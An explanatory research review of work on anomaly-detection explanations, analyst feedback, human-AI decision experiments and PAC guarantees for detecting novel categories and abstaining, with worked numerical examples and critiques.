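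OutFormer's first place calls for some caution because the researchers who developed it also built the benchmark. They have withheld the test answers for 200 of the datasets and run a public leaderboard on those datasets, so other groups can test their detectors under the same conditions.

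## Tests of explanations with simulated and human recipients

Dietterich's group designed its sequential feature explanations to shorten an analyst's search through the data behind an anomaly alert. For example, a detector might flag an employee whose account shows an unusual amount of copying and printing. He may be stealing documents or working to a deadline. The analyst may have thousands of variables on the account, and the anomaly score doesn't show which to look at first. The group tested its explanations on simulated analysts. Weld's group later tested other kinds of explanation on people.

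### Revealing one feature at a time

In the scheme of Siddiqui and colleagues, the analyst first sees only the feature that the method ranks as most important to the high anomaly score. If she cannot decide from that, she sees the second feature as well, and so on until she can. The researchers assumed that her effort grows with the number of features she sees, so they measured an explanation by its "minimum feature prefix". For an anomaly *x*, an analyst *a* and an ordering of the features *E* = (*e*₁, *e*₂, …),

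MFP(*x*, *a*, *E*) = the smallest *i* for which *a* recognises *x* as an anomaly from features *e*₁ to *e*ᵢ.

The best possible value is 1. To produce an ordering, the program needs a detector that estimates a density *f*, which indicates how common a combination of values is, and that can do so for any subset of the features. The researchers compared four methods:

- Independent marginal ranks the features by how rare each value is on its own, with the rarest first.
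- Sequential marginal also starts with the rarest value, but then keeps adding whichever feature makes the combination shown so far as rare as possible.
- Independent dropout removes each feature in turn from the full record. The feature whose removal makes the rest look most normal comes first.
- Sequential dropout removes that first feature permanently and repeats the procedure on what is left.

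An invented example shows how the orderings can differ. A detector flags a computer session that has three features. The account's owner is out of the building, as in 20 per cent of all sessions. The log-in comes from her desk computer, as in 50 per cent. The session includes printing, as in 30 per cent, and printing is unrelated to the other two features. Each feature is normal on its own, but only 1 session in 1,000 combines an absent owner with a log-in from her desk. The analyst in this example is convinced once she sees a combination that occurs in fewer than 1 session in 100.

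| Method | First | Second | Third | Features needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent marginal | Absence | Printing | Desk log-in | 3 |
| Sequential marginal | Absence | Desk log-in | Printing | 2 |
| Independent dropout | Absence | Desk log-in | Printing | 2 |
| Sequential dropout | Absence | Printing | Desk log-in | 3 |

Independent marginal puts printing second because printing is rarer than a desk log-in. The analyst then sees an absent owner and some printing, which occur together in 6 per cent of sessions, so she needs another feature. Sequential marginal chooses the desk log-in instead, because it occurs with an absent owner in 0.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 6 per cent for printing.

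But sequential marginal can fail too. If only 10 per cent of sessions included printing, it would start with printing, the rarest single value, and the analyst would need all three features. In the journal version, Siddiqui and colleagues noted that such interactions can make the method's ordering arbitrarily worse than the best one. They also proved that finding the best ordering is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it quickly when there are many features.

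That proof required a precise model of the analyst. The researchers assumed she is convinced when the density of the *i* feature values she has seen falls below a threshold *τ*ᵢ, set so that a small share *α* of all cases would fall below it on the same features. The best ordering minimises the number of features she needs, averaged over several values of *α*. They wrote a search program that finds this ordering if it runs for long enough. Their best quick method came close to its results.

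### A classifier in place of the analyst

The researchers tested the four methods on more than 10,000 of the group's 2013 benchmarks, made from seven datasets with 3 to 11 features each. The simulated analyst was a set of classifiers called random forests, each a collection of decision trees that vote. The researchers trained a separate forest for every combination of features in a dataset to estimate the probability that a case is normal from those features alone. A dataset with 10 features requires 1,023 forests.

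As the program revealed more features of an anomaly, it used the forest to estimate the probability of "normal" from the features shown so far. It counted the anomaly as detected when this probability fell to a set threshold, and averaged the results over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The detector was an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures. The test included only anomalies that the detector had ranked in the top 10 per cent, because an analyst would be unlikely to see the others. For comparison, the researchers included random orderings and an oracle that used the simulated analyst to find the best set of features of each size.

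All four methods did better than random orderings. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than the dropout methods, and were significantly better on four of the seven datasets. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that dropout gives a weak signal at the start because removing any one feature from a full record often has much the same effect, so the first choice, which matters most, rests on small differences.

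Sequential marginal did almost as well as independent marginal on most datasets and slightly better on one. The oracle needed only about one feature on most datasets, so cases like the invented log-in were probably rare in these benchmarks. The detector's quality also mattered. When the researchers replaced its density estimates with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the sequential method often beat the independent one and nearly matched the oracle on all but one dataset. They recommended sequential marginal overall.

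They also tested the methods on a larger, standard dataset of network traffic, with about 620,000 records, 41 features and about 4,000 intrusions. Both marginal methods needed close to one feature on average, and the dropout methods needed significantly more.

These are good results, but the simulated analyst has advantages over a person. It learned from the true labels, doesn't get tired, and works without information about what the features mean. But it can't do some things a person would do, such as phone the employee's manager to ask about a deadline. The researchers acknowledged that a different type of classifier might have changed the results.

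A more serious limitation is that the minimum feature prefix covers only true anomalies. The researchers designed the marginal methods to make an analyst decide quickly that a case is an anomaly. This helps when the case is an anomaly, but many alarms are false, and the same methods would show the analyst the most suspicious facts about a harmless employee first. Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that the explanations might not help analysts clear normal cases any faster. They did not measure whether the explanations would lead analysts to accuse more innocent people, although they could have used the simulated analyst to make a first estimate.

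### Learning from the analyst's verdicts

An explanation also can't correct a detector that looks for the wrong things. If the detector flags a real threat for an irrelevant reason, a faithful explanation will list the irrelevant features first. Siddiqui and colleagues thought solving this problem would probably require feedback from the analyst, which Dietterich's group also studied.

Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, described a program that shows the analyst the highest-ranked case, asks whether it is an anomaly, and re-ranks the remaining cases before choosing the next one. They built it on LODA, the detector that projects data onto random lines. If *z*ₘ is how surprising a case looks on line *m*, LODA's score is the plain average of these values. Das and colleagues used a weighted sum instead,

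score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …,

and let the analyst's verdicts change the weights.

Suppose a harmless case has surprise values of 6 and 1 on two lines, and a real anomaly has 2 and 4. With equal weights of 0.5, the harmless case scores 3.5 and the anomaly 3, so the analyst sees the harmless one first and rejects it. If the program then changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7, the scores become 2.5 and 3.4, and the anomaly moves ahead. Other cases that looked odd only on the first line also move down.

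The program chooses the weights that minimise a total penalty. The penalty increases when a labelled anomaly scores outside the top 3 per cent, when a labelled normal case scores inside it, and when a normal case outscores an anomaly. A final term keeps the weights close to their original values, since LODA was already a reasonable detector.

The researchers tested the method on eight public datasets and on smaller samples of four of them, limiting the analyst to 60 or 100 verdicts. They counted the true anomalies that the analyst saw within that limit. They rejected the AUC because using it means assuming that somebody is willing to investigate every case.

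The method found more anomalies than unmodified LODA in all 12 tests and was usually among the best of the methods compared. Das and colleagues plotted anomalies found against verdicts given, but did not calculate an average gain per query. The gain depended on the problem. On the Shuttle data, nearly all of LODA's highest-ranked cases were already anomalies, which left little to improve. A rival system that combined detectors with an ordinary classifier did better on a sample of forest data. The "expert" in all these tests was a program that gave the correct answer from the labels every time.

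Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, developed a simpler way to update the weights. One of their examples of a false alarm is a password file, which programs use in an unusual pattern for reasons that any security analyst would understand. They wrote the anomaly score as −*w*·*φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is a list of numbers describing the case, such as the branches it follows in an Isolation Forest. Let *y* be +1 if the analyst calls the case an anomaly and −1 if she calls it normal. The simpler of their two loss functions is *y* *w*·*φ*(*x*), and one step towards a lower loss changes the weights to

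*w* − *ηyφ*(*x*),

where *η* is the size of the step. A verdict of "normal" therefore lowers the score of the password file and of other cases that follow the same branches. The step size is the only setting to choose, whereas the earlier method had several. Under fairly general conditions, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights anyone could have chosen in hindsight. But as the researchers acknowledge, the loss only stands in for what they wanted, which was to find anomalies quickly.

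They report that feedback significantly increased the rate of finding anomalies on benchmark data, and that their method improved on that of Das and colleagues. They also used records from a DARPA exercise in which a "red team" of testers attacked computers running several operating systems over several days. Malicious files, processes and network connections were extremely rare, and the program found them significantly earlier with feedback than without it. The attacks were realistic, but the measures were the number of malicious items found per case investigated and the number of cases investigated before finding the first malicious item. Both can be calculated from a list of known malicious items, without a working analyst.

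The 2019 comparison *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* has no results for the 2018 method on two large datasets because the method's code crashed when run for 3,000 rounds of feedback.

Astronomers have used the approach with real experts. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) adapted the method of Das and colleagues to Isolation Forest, and *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (2019) applied this version to astronomical data. More recently, the Fink project, which processes alerts about changing objects in the sky, collected experts' verdicts through a Telegram bot and periodically retrained its detector.

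The experts consistently rejected eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that regularly block each other's light. According to *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026), most of these stars dropped out of the top-ranked candidates after training. This is better evidence than a test with an error-free oracle, but it covers only eclipsing binaries, the one class with enough unanimous verdicts. The experts had no common definition of an anomaly, so one expert's feedback could make the ranking worse for another. A second astronomy project, *SNAD* (2026), also includes the method in its software.

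FLI's contribution to this work is uncertain. The first version of the explanation study names no funder and predates the grants, and the copy of the Das paper on Oregon State's website names no funder either. The only publication Kumar lists for Dietterich's grant is a theoretical paper on anomaly detection, although the list of talks includes "Toward Explainable Uncertainty". The publication list is not conclusive, because it omits a 2018 paper that Dietterich discusses in the interview on the same page. It also omits the 2018 feedback study. Three of that study's six authors worked at Galois, a Portland company, and its attack data came from the DARPA exercise.

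In slides for a 2021 talk, *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich graded AI against the practices of organisations that handle dangerous technology with few accidents. He gave it a B for detecting anomalies and near misses but a D for explaining them, commenting "only basic techniques". For teams of people and AI, he gave a C for detection, noting "some work on user feedback", and another D for explanation.

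### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Weld and his colleagues tested explanations on people making decisions with an AI system's help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues acknowledge support from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Microsoft Research, but do not mention FLI.

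Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. But in the studies that Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the system was usually more accurate on its own than with a person. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants could have done better by always agreeing with it. Such a study can't show whether an explanation helps people judge a recommendation or persuades them to accept it.

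The researchers therefore chose tasks and examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Pilot studies gave the figures for people:

| Task | Examples | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is a book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| Law school admission questions | 20 | 67% | 65% |

The researchers recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk, with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, a technique called LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law questions, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book. Participants earned money for each correct answer. In the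 review tasks they also received a bonus for exceeding 90 per cent accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI because it was right 84 per cent of the time.

People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for unassisted participants in the main study. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Accuracy on the beer reviews was 88 per cent when the AI explained its preferred answer, and the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Highlights chosen by a researcher did not significantly improve on the AI's own.

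The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more likely to agree with it in both cases. On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation were about 5 per cent more accurate on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to distrust the AI. The figures for the AI's mistakes come from many people but few examples, since it made only eight errors in each set of reviews and seven on the law questions.

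Bansal and colleagues also tried to discourage blind agreement. In an "adaptive" condition, the AI explained only its preferred answer when it was confident, but also explained the second-best answer when it was not. People agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. The method also provides no warning of errors the AI makes with high confidence, the unknown unknowns that worried Dietterich and Weld. In each set of reviews, the AI's confidence was above the threshold for only one of its eight errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about such confident errors.

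Participants often liked explanations that did not help them. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the adaptive explanations written by a researcher rated the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but there was no corresponding difference in accuracy. Of 409 participants who described how they had worked, only 17 mentioned using explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while more had used the highlights to read faster. The mismatch between ratings and accuracy is a reason for caution about studies that measure satisfaction, such as CoBot's dialogue study, in which people judged whether the robot's new account met their expectations.

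Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should inform people rather than just convince them. Sequential feature explanations could also convince without informing, because the marginal methods choose whatever evidence will most quickly convince an analyst that a case is an anomaly. Tests with the simulated analyst could not show how the order of features affects a person's judgement, because the simulated estimate depends only on which features have been shown, whereas people tend to give too much weight to whatever they see first.

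### When explanations might still help

The experiment does not rule out that explanations help under other conditions. The researchers studied non-specialists, tested only highlighted text and short arguments, and measured accuracy but not speed. An experienced doctor might recognise a bad medical argument that a layperson would accept. Explanations that encourage agreement can also improve users' results when the AI system is much more accurate than they are, as the earlier studies found, although the system would usually do better on its own.

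The timing of the recommendation may also matter. In the review tasks, people saw the AI's answer before they had formed their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing it afterwards, or giving people the best evidence for each option without a recommendation. They cite earlier experiments in which people did better when they answered first, although the human-AI teams still did not outperform the AI alone. Answering first also takes longer, which may remove one of the main reasons for using an AI system.

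Their most encouraging example is an explanation of a whole model instead of a single decision. Medical experts examined a system that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia, and its explanations showed that it treated a history of asthma as a sign of lower risk. The experts suspected it had learned a misleading pattern. As overseers, they were looking for a fault in the system, whereas the participants in Bansal's experiment had to decide, case by case, whether to accept an AI system's answer.

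## Mathematical guarantees for knowing when not to answer

A system that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong leaves people with fewer bad recommendations to catch. But it has to decline on the right inputs, and an experiment only measures how well it does this on one dataset. Between 2016 and 2018, Dietterich's group at Oregon State and Liang's group at Stanford proved theorems that guarantee a level of performance under stated conditions. The two Oregon State papers acknowledge FLI funding, and Kumar lists the two Stanford papers under Liang's grant.

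The Oregon State theorems give what learning theorists call "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees. A PAC guarantee allows the result to miss its target by a small amount *ε*, with a small probability *δ* that an unrepresentative sample makes the error larger than *ε*. The user chooses both numbers, and the theorem gives the amount of data needed.

### Why rare patterns need few examples

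In *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2016) wanted to explain why anomaly detectors learn so quickly. In data with many features, distance is a poor guide to what is unusual, and estimating how common each combination of values is should take a huge amount of data. With a standard method, the squared error falls with the sample size *N* as *N*^(−4/(4+*d*)), where *d* is the number of features. Halving the error takes about 11 times as much data with 10 features and about 11,600 times as much with 50.

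The researchers' answer was that detectors such as Isolation Forest solve an easier problem. They only need to know how often certain patterns occur. A pattern *h* is any yes-or-no property of a case, such as "the program opened the password file and then a network connection". If *P*(*h*) is the share of the data with the pattern and *U*(*h*) is the share that would have it by chance, the ratio

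*f*(*h*) = *P*(*h*) / *U*(*h*)

measures how rare the pattern is after allowing for its complexity. An ideal detector would flag a case if any of its patterns had a ratio of *τ* or less, where *τ* is a threshold set by the user.

The algorithm in the paper estimates each ratio from *N* examples and flags a case if any of its patterns has an estimate of at most *τ* + *ε*/2. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it will flag every case that has a pattern with a true ratio of *τ* or less, and pass every case whose patterns all have ratios above *τ* + *ε*. It may do either with the cases in between. For a finite set of patterns, the theorem requires

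*N* ≥ (2 / (*ε*² *U*²)) × ln(2*H* / *δ*),

where *H* is the number of patterns and *U* is the smallest of the chance frequencies.

The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, to bound the chance that a single pattern's estimated ratio is off by more than *ε*/2. Adding up the bounds for all the patterns limits the chance that any estimate is off by that much. Because each bound shrinks exponentially as *N* grows, covering many more patterns requires only slightly more data.

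Suppose the data have 50 yes-or-no features, and the patterns are single features and pairs of features. There are then 1,275 patterns, and the smallest chance frequency is 1/4. For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives about 35,000 examples. With 500 features there are almost a hundred times as many patterns, but the number of examples needed rises only to about 49,000.

Each feature added to the longest pattern halves *U* and so quadruples the amount of data required. Patterns of ten features would need more than 65,000 times as much data as pairs.

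Isolation Forest's patterns are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and there are infinitely many of them. For such cases, the researchers proved a second version that replaces the number of patterns with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the patterns can pick out every possible subset. For boxes it is twice the number of features, so the amount of data needed still grows slowly.

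Siddiqui and colleagues tested the theory on three benchmarks with 9 to 50 features, using boxes with at most 1, 4, 7 or 10 cuts. Performance levelled off at around 1,000 examples, even with 50 features. A detector that scored each case by its single rarest pattern roughly matched or beat Isolation Forest on two benchmarks and did slightly worse on the third.

The theorem covers all rare patterns, including those unrelated to the anomalies a user wants to find. On forest cover data, the simplest boxes gave the best final results, probably because the more complex ones picked up irrelevant rare patterns. The researchers also thought that such a mismatch explained why one detector got worse with more data. More data made its frequency estimates more accurate, but its scores happened to match the labelled anomalies better with small samples.

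The guarantee also depends on the training data coming from the process that the detector will monitor. If an office installs new software, a rare pattern may become routine, and the detector will keep flagging it until someone retrains it.

### Setting an alarm for new categories

Dietterich's proposal had relied partly on conformal prediction, so his team tested how it handled categories missing from the training data. According to the progress report in Kumar, more training data made one classifier increasingly confident that the new objects belonged to categories in its training data. A deep network trained on small photographs had a similar problem with character images from the computer game NetHack. The team concluded that it needed a new method.

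*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) addresses the open category problem, in which a classifier is given objects of kinds absent from its training data. One example is a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples to monitor the environment. If a sample contains a species absent from the training data, the program will count it as one of the known species and distort the survey. The researchers wanted an alarm that would catch a chosen share of the new species, say 95 per cent, and send those specimens to a scientist.

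An anomaly detector's threshold is easy to set for a chosen false alarm rate, because that requires only the scores of known objects. Setting it for a chosen miss rate seems to require labelled examples of the new objects, which nobody has.

The researchers got around this by using two datasets. The clean dataset contains only objects from known categories. The other is an unlabelled mixture of the kinds of objects the system will meet in use, and a share *α* of them are from new categories. Dietterich suggested that for a self-driving car, the mixture could come from cars on highways around the world.

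For any score *x*, let *F*₀(*x*) be the share of known objects that score *x* or less, *F*ₐ(*x*) the same share for new objects, and *F*ₘ(*x*) the share for the mixture. Since the mixture consists of known and new objects,

*F*ₘ(*x*) = (1 − *α*) *F*₀(*x*) + *α* *F*ₐ(*x*).

The two collections provide estimates of *F*₀ and *F*ₘ. If *α* is known, the only unknown is *F*ₐ:

*F*ₐ(*x*) = (*F*ₘ(*x*) − (1 − *α*) *F*₀(*x*)) / *α*.

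This is the share of new objects that a threshold of *x* would miss. The program chooses the highest observed score at which the estimate is at most *q*, the miss rate the user will tolerate. This choice meets the target with the fewest false alarms.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the mixture is new. At a certain score, *F*₀ is 0.90 and *F*ₘ is 0.811. Then

*F*ₐ = (0.811 − 0.9 × 0.90) / 0.1 = 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01.

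A threshold at this score misses 1 per cent of new objects. It also raises a false alarm for the 10 per cent of known objects that have higher scores. Among 1,000 objects from the mixture, it would raise about 99 correct alarms and 90 false ones.

The calculation is very sensitive to errors. If the estimate of *F*ₘ were 0.816 instead of 0.811, the estimated miss rate would be 6 per cent. If it were 0.806, the result would be minus 4 per cent, which is impossible. Dividing by *α* turns an error of 0.005 into an error of 0.05. Chance alone typically produces an error of 0.005 in a sample of about 6,000 objects.

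### How much data the guarantee needs

The theorem says how large the samples must be to control this error. If each collection contains *n* objects and

*n* > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − *δ*))) × (1/*ε*)² × ((2 − *α*)/*α*)²,

then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the threshold will miss no more than a share *q* + *ε* of new objects.

The proof uses an inequality from the mathematician Pascal Massart that limits how far a curve estimated from a sample can be from the true one at any point. Calculating *F*ₐ multiplies an error in *F*ₘ by 1/*α* and an error in *F*₀ by (1 − *α*)/*α*. These factors add up to (2 − *α*)/*α*, so if neither curve is off by more than *αε*/(2 − *α*), the miss rate cannot be off by more than *ε*. Because this holds at every score at once, it also holds at the score the program picks.

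Suppose a user wants to miss at most 5 per cent of new objects, and sets *q* = 0.01, *ε* = 0.04 and *δ* = 0.05. The required sizes are:

| Share of new objects in the mixture | Objects needed in each collection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12,300 |
| 10% | 493,000 |
| 1% | 54 million |

Dietterich told FLI that his team could guarantee, with high probability, that it would find 99 per cent of new objects. At *α* = 0.1 and the same *δ*, the formula requires at least 7.9 million objects in each collection for this guarantee, however the user divides the permitted 1 per cent between *q* and *ε*. The requirement grows so quickly as new objects become rarer because their effect on the mixture shrinks in proportion to their share, while sampling error falls only with the square root of *n*.

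In practice, much smaller samples were often enough. Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with nine measurements per object, where three or four of the nine were unusually high in new objects. The anomaly detector was Isolation Forest. With a target of 95 per cent, the average detection rates over 100 runs were:

| Share of new objects | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 | False alarm rate at *n* = 10,000 |
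|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 1.4% |

The method did worst on mixtures that contained only one new object on average. It performed well with 10,000 objects and a 10 per cent share of new ones, although the theorem would have required about 862,000 objects to guarantee the detection rate that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. The bound is therefore very conservative, at least for data like these.

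Small samples often produce an estimated curve for *F*ₐ that falls in places, which the true curve never does. The researchers tried a standard repair, replacing the estimate with the closest curve that never falls. For a 1 per cent share and 10,000 objects, this raised the detection rate from 91.8 to 98.1 per cent, but it also raised the false alarm rate from about 5 to about 50 per cent. They kept the unrepaired curve.

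### The cost of a poor detector

The guarantee on missed objects holds however bad the anomaly detector is. If a detector scored objects at random, known and new objects would have the same distribution of scores, so the program would have to raise an alarm for 99 per cent of known objects to catch 99 per cent of new ones.

The researchers also ran the method on benchmarks, treating some of the classes in each dataset as new. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent. Images were much harder. In one test, they trained a network on 200 categories of small photographs, treated 800 others as new, and based the anomaly score on the network's confidence. When a tenth of the mixture was new and the target was 98 per cent, the method caught 92.6 per cent of new objects and raised false alarms for 67.7 per cent of known ones.

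In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with different sample sizes and found false alarm rates from 0.06 to 85 per cent across the six datasets. Isolation Forest had a very high false alarm rate on the forest-cover data, although its detection rate was close to the 95 per cent target. The acknowledgements of this longer version do not include FLI.

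The 2022 paper also showed how to calculate an upper limit on the false alarm rate once the program has chosen a threshold. With 10,000 clean objects and *δ* = 0.05, the true rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the rate among those objects. Users can use this limit to identify a poor detector before they deploy it, but calculating it does not lower the false alarm rate.

### When nobody knows the share of new objects

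So far *α* has been a known number, but a real user will seldom know it exactly. The theorem still holds if the user supplies an upper bound, provided that new objects tend to score at least as high as known ones. In the worked example, suppose the user assumes a share of 11 per cent when the true share is 10. The estimated miss rate at the same score is then

(0.811 − 0.89 × 0.90) / 0.11 = 0.09,

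although the threshold really misses 1 per cent. The program will choose a lower threshold, which is safer but raises more false alarms. In the 2018 experiments, overestimates of up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false alarm rate by 1 to 34.

An underestimate is worse. If the user assumes 8 per cent, the formula gives a miss rate of minus 21 per cent, so the program treats the threshold as safe and looks for a higher one. The guarantee no longer applies, and the user gets no warning.

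For safety, a user needs an upper bound on *α*, but the data alone cannot supply a reliable one. Any share of new objects larger than the true one fits the mixture equally well, because one can always count some of the known objects as new. At the extreme, every object could be new. In his 2021 slides, Dietterich wrote that under reasonable assumptions one can obtain an estimate that is very probably a lower bound on *α*.

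In their journal version, Liu and colleagues compared nine ways of estimating the share and found several that worked well with enough data. They recommended calculating three of the estimates and, if the three were similar, using the one from their own method. If not, they recommended a method called C-ROC, which tended to underestimate the share in their tests. This may be a reasonable way to get good average results, but when the estimates disagree, it risks underestimating the share, which is the more dangerous error. An expert on the insects of a particular river might provide a sounder upper bound.

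### New objects that differ from the sample

Even with the right *α*, the theorem assumes that future new objects come from the same source as the new objects in the mixture. If the highway sample contains mattresses and escaped horses, the threshold will suit those, and an object of some other kind might score below it and go undetected. The researchers considered the assumption appropriate for an insect survey but not for a setting with an adversary, who can choose objects that score below the threshold.

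The known objects in the mixture must also resemble those in the clean collection. Suppose the clean photographs show cars in good weather but the mixture includes rain, which makes its known objects look slightly stranger. At the score in the worked example, 88 per cent of them fall below the threshold instead of 90. *F*ₘ drops to 0.793, and the estimated miss rate becomes minus 17 per cent. The program will raise the threshold and miss more new objects than the user allowed.

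### A parser that answers only when every candidate agrees

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani et al., 2016), Liang's group obtained a stricter guarantee for a narrower task, translating questions into formal database queries. Their parser either gives the right translation or answers "don't know".

More than one mapping from questions to outputs usually fits a set of training examples. An ordinary learning algorithm picks one and uses it for every new question. The unanimous parser considers all the mappings that fit the examples, and answers only if they all give the same output. If the true mapping is among them, that answer must be correct. The parser also answers as many questions as any parser can without risking an error, because when two mappings disagree, either could be right.

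Suppose each word contributes some symbols to the output, possibly none, and word order does not matter. The training data contain three questions:

| Question | Output |
|---|---|
| population of Texas | population, TX |
| rivers in Texas | river, TX |
| rivers in Utah | river, UT |

The symbol "river" could come from the word "rivers" or from "in", because those two words always occur together. Likewise, "population" could come from "population" or from "of", so there are four possible mappings. All four translate "population of Utah" as "population, UT", so the parser answers. For "rivers of Utah" they give four different outputs, so the parser returns "don't know", although a person would find the question easy.

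Khani and colleagues wrote the training data as a system of linear equations. In the example, taking the words of the first question, subtracting those of the second and adding those of the third gives "population of Utah". Any mapping that fits the three examples must combine their outputs in the same way, so the answer is certain even though the meaning of "of" remains ambiguous. The experiments used units more complex than single words to capture some of a question's context and structure. According to Kumar, the method worked on a standard set of questions about US geography.

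The guarantee requires the true mapping to be one of those the parser considers. For example, "Mississippi" is both a state and a river. If each word can have only one meaning and all the training questions are about the state, the candidate mappings may all agree on the wrong reading of a question about the river's length. A mislabelled training example also excludes the true mapping, so the parser would either give wrong answers without abstaining or find no mapping that fits.

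### Estimating the error rate without labels

The fourth result, from *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016), is a way to estimate how often a trained model is wrong under new conditions when nobody has labelled any of the new data. It does not decide whether to answer a particular question, but an overseer could use the estimate to take a system out of service when the weather or the users change.

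Formally, they wanted the average loss

*R*(*θ*) = E[*L*(*θ*; *x*, *y*)],

where *θ* is the fixed model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer and *L* the penalty for the model's output. This is impossible without further assumptions, because unlabelled inputs contain no information about how the right answers relate to them. The researchers assumed that each input has three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. They did not need the new data to resemble the training data or to follow any particular type of distribution.

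A simplified case shows how three views can replace labels. Three detectors use different sensors to decide whether a road is clear. Each is equally accurate on clear and blocked roads, and their errors are independent. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ be their accuracies, and define *c*ᵢ = 2*a*ᵢ − 1. If detectors *i* and *j* agree on a share *A*ᵢⱼ of roads, then

2*A*ᵢⱼ − 1 = *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ.

Anyone can measure the agreement rates without knowing which roads were clear. Suppose that they are 74 per cent for the first and second detectors, 66 for the first and third, and 62 for the second and third. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

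*c*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

and the first detector is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 and 70 per cent for the others. Two detectors would not be enough, because they would supply one equation for two unknowns. The equations also fit accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, so one needs some reason to believe that the detectors do better than chance.

Steinhardt and Liang solved a more general version using equations for averages and products of the quantities that make up the loss. Similar equations hold for the gradient of the loss, so a developer can use unlabelled data both to measure a model's error and to adapt it to new conditions.

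Shared causes of error break the assumption. If fog confuses both of the first two sensors, their detectors will agree more often because they make the same mistakes. Suppose this raises their agreement from 74 to 82 per cent while their accuracies stay the same. The formula now estimates the first detector's accuracy at 96 per cent, when it is still only 90 per cent. An overseer would particularly want a correct estimate in fog.

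### What each guarantee buys

| Method | What it fixes | What the user has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rare patterns | The detector flags every case with a sufficiently rare pattern | Rare patterns are the ones that matter |
| Open category threshold | The share of new objects missed | *α* is not too low, and later objects resemble those in the samples |
| Unanimous parser | No wrong answers | The true mapping is among the candidates |
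| Three views | The accuracy of an estimated error rate | The views are independent, given the right answer |

The open category threshold limits how often the system fails to flag a new object, but it allows any number of false alarms. The unanimous parser never gives a wrong answer if its assumption holds, but it may refuse any number of questions. An alarm that always sounds would satisfy the first guarantee, and a parser that always replies "don't know" would satisfy the second, so only experiments can show whether a method that meets its guarantee is also useful.

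A guaranteed rate is also an average, so it may hide a serious weakness. If deer make up 1 per cent of the new objects a car encounters, a threshold that misses 1 per cent of new objects could miss every deer.

Dietterich ran into the same limit when he extended these guarantees to systems that take a series of actions. In unpublished work with Jesse Hostetler, described in the 2021 slides, a person decides whether to let an AI assistant carry out a plan. The assistant first gives a range for some measure of how the plan will go, such as the total reward at each step. The researchers estimate the range from many trial runs, then use a method from conformal prediction to widen it to fit a separate set of runs.

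In a simulation of controlling invasive trees along a river, the ranges met their target in all 16 tests, compared with none before the adjustment. In battles in the computer game StarCraft, they met it in 5 of 16 tests, or 14 after allowing for sampling error. Dietterich stressed that a guarantee of 80 per cent applies across all starting situations, not to each one. The person who has to approve a plan is usually interested in the case at hand, but Dietterich cited a proof that a guarantee for every individual case is impossible.

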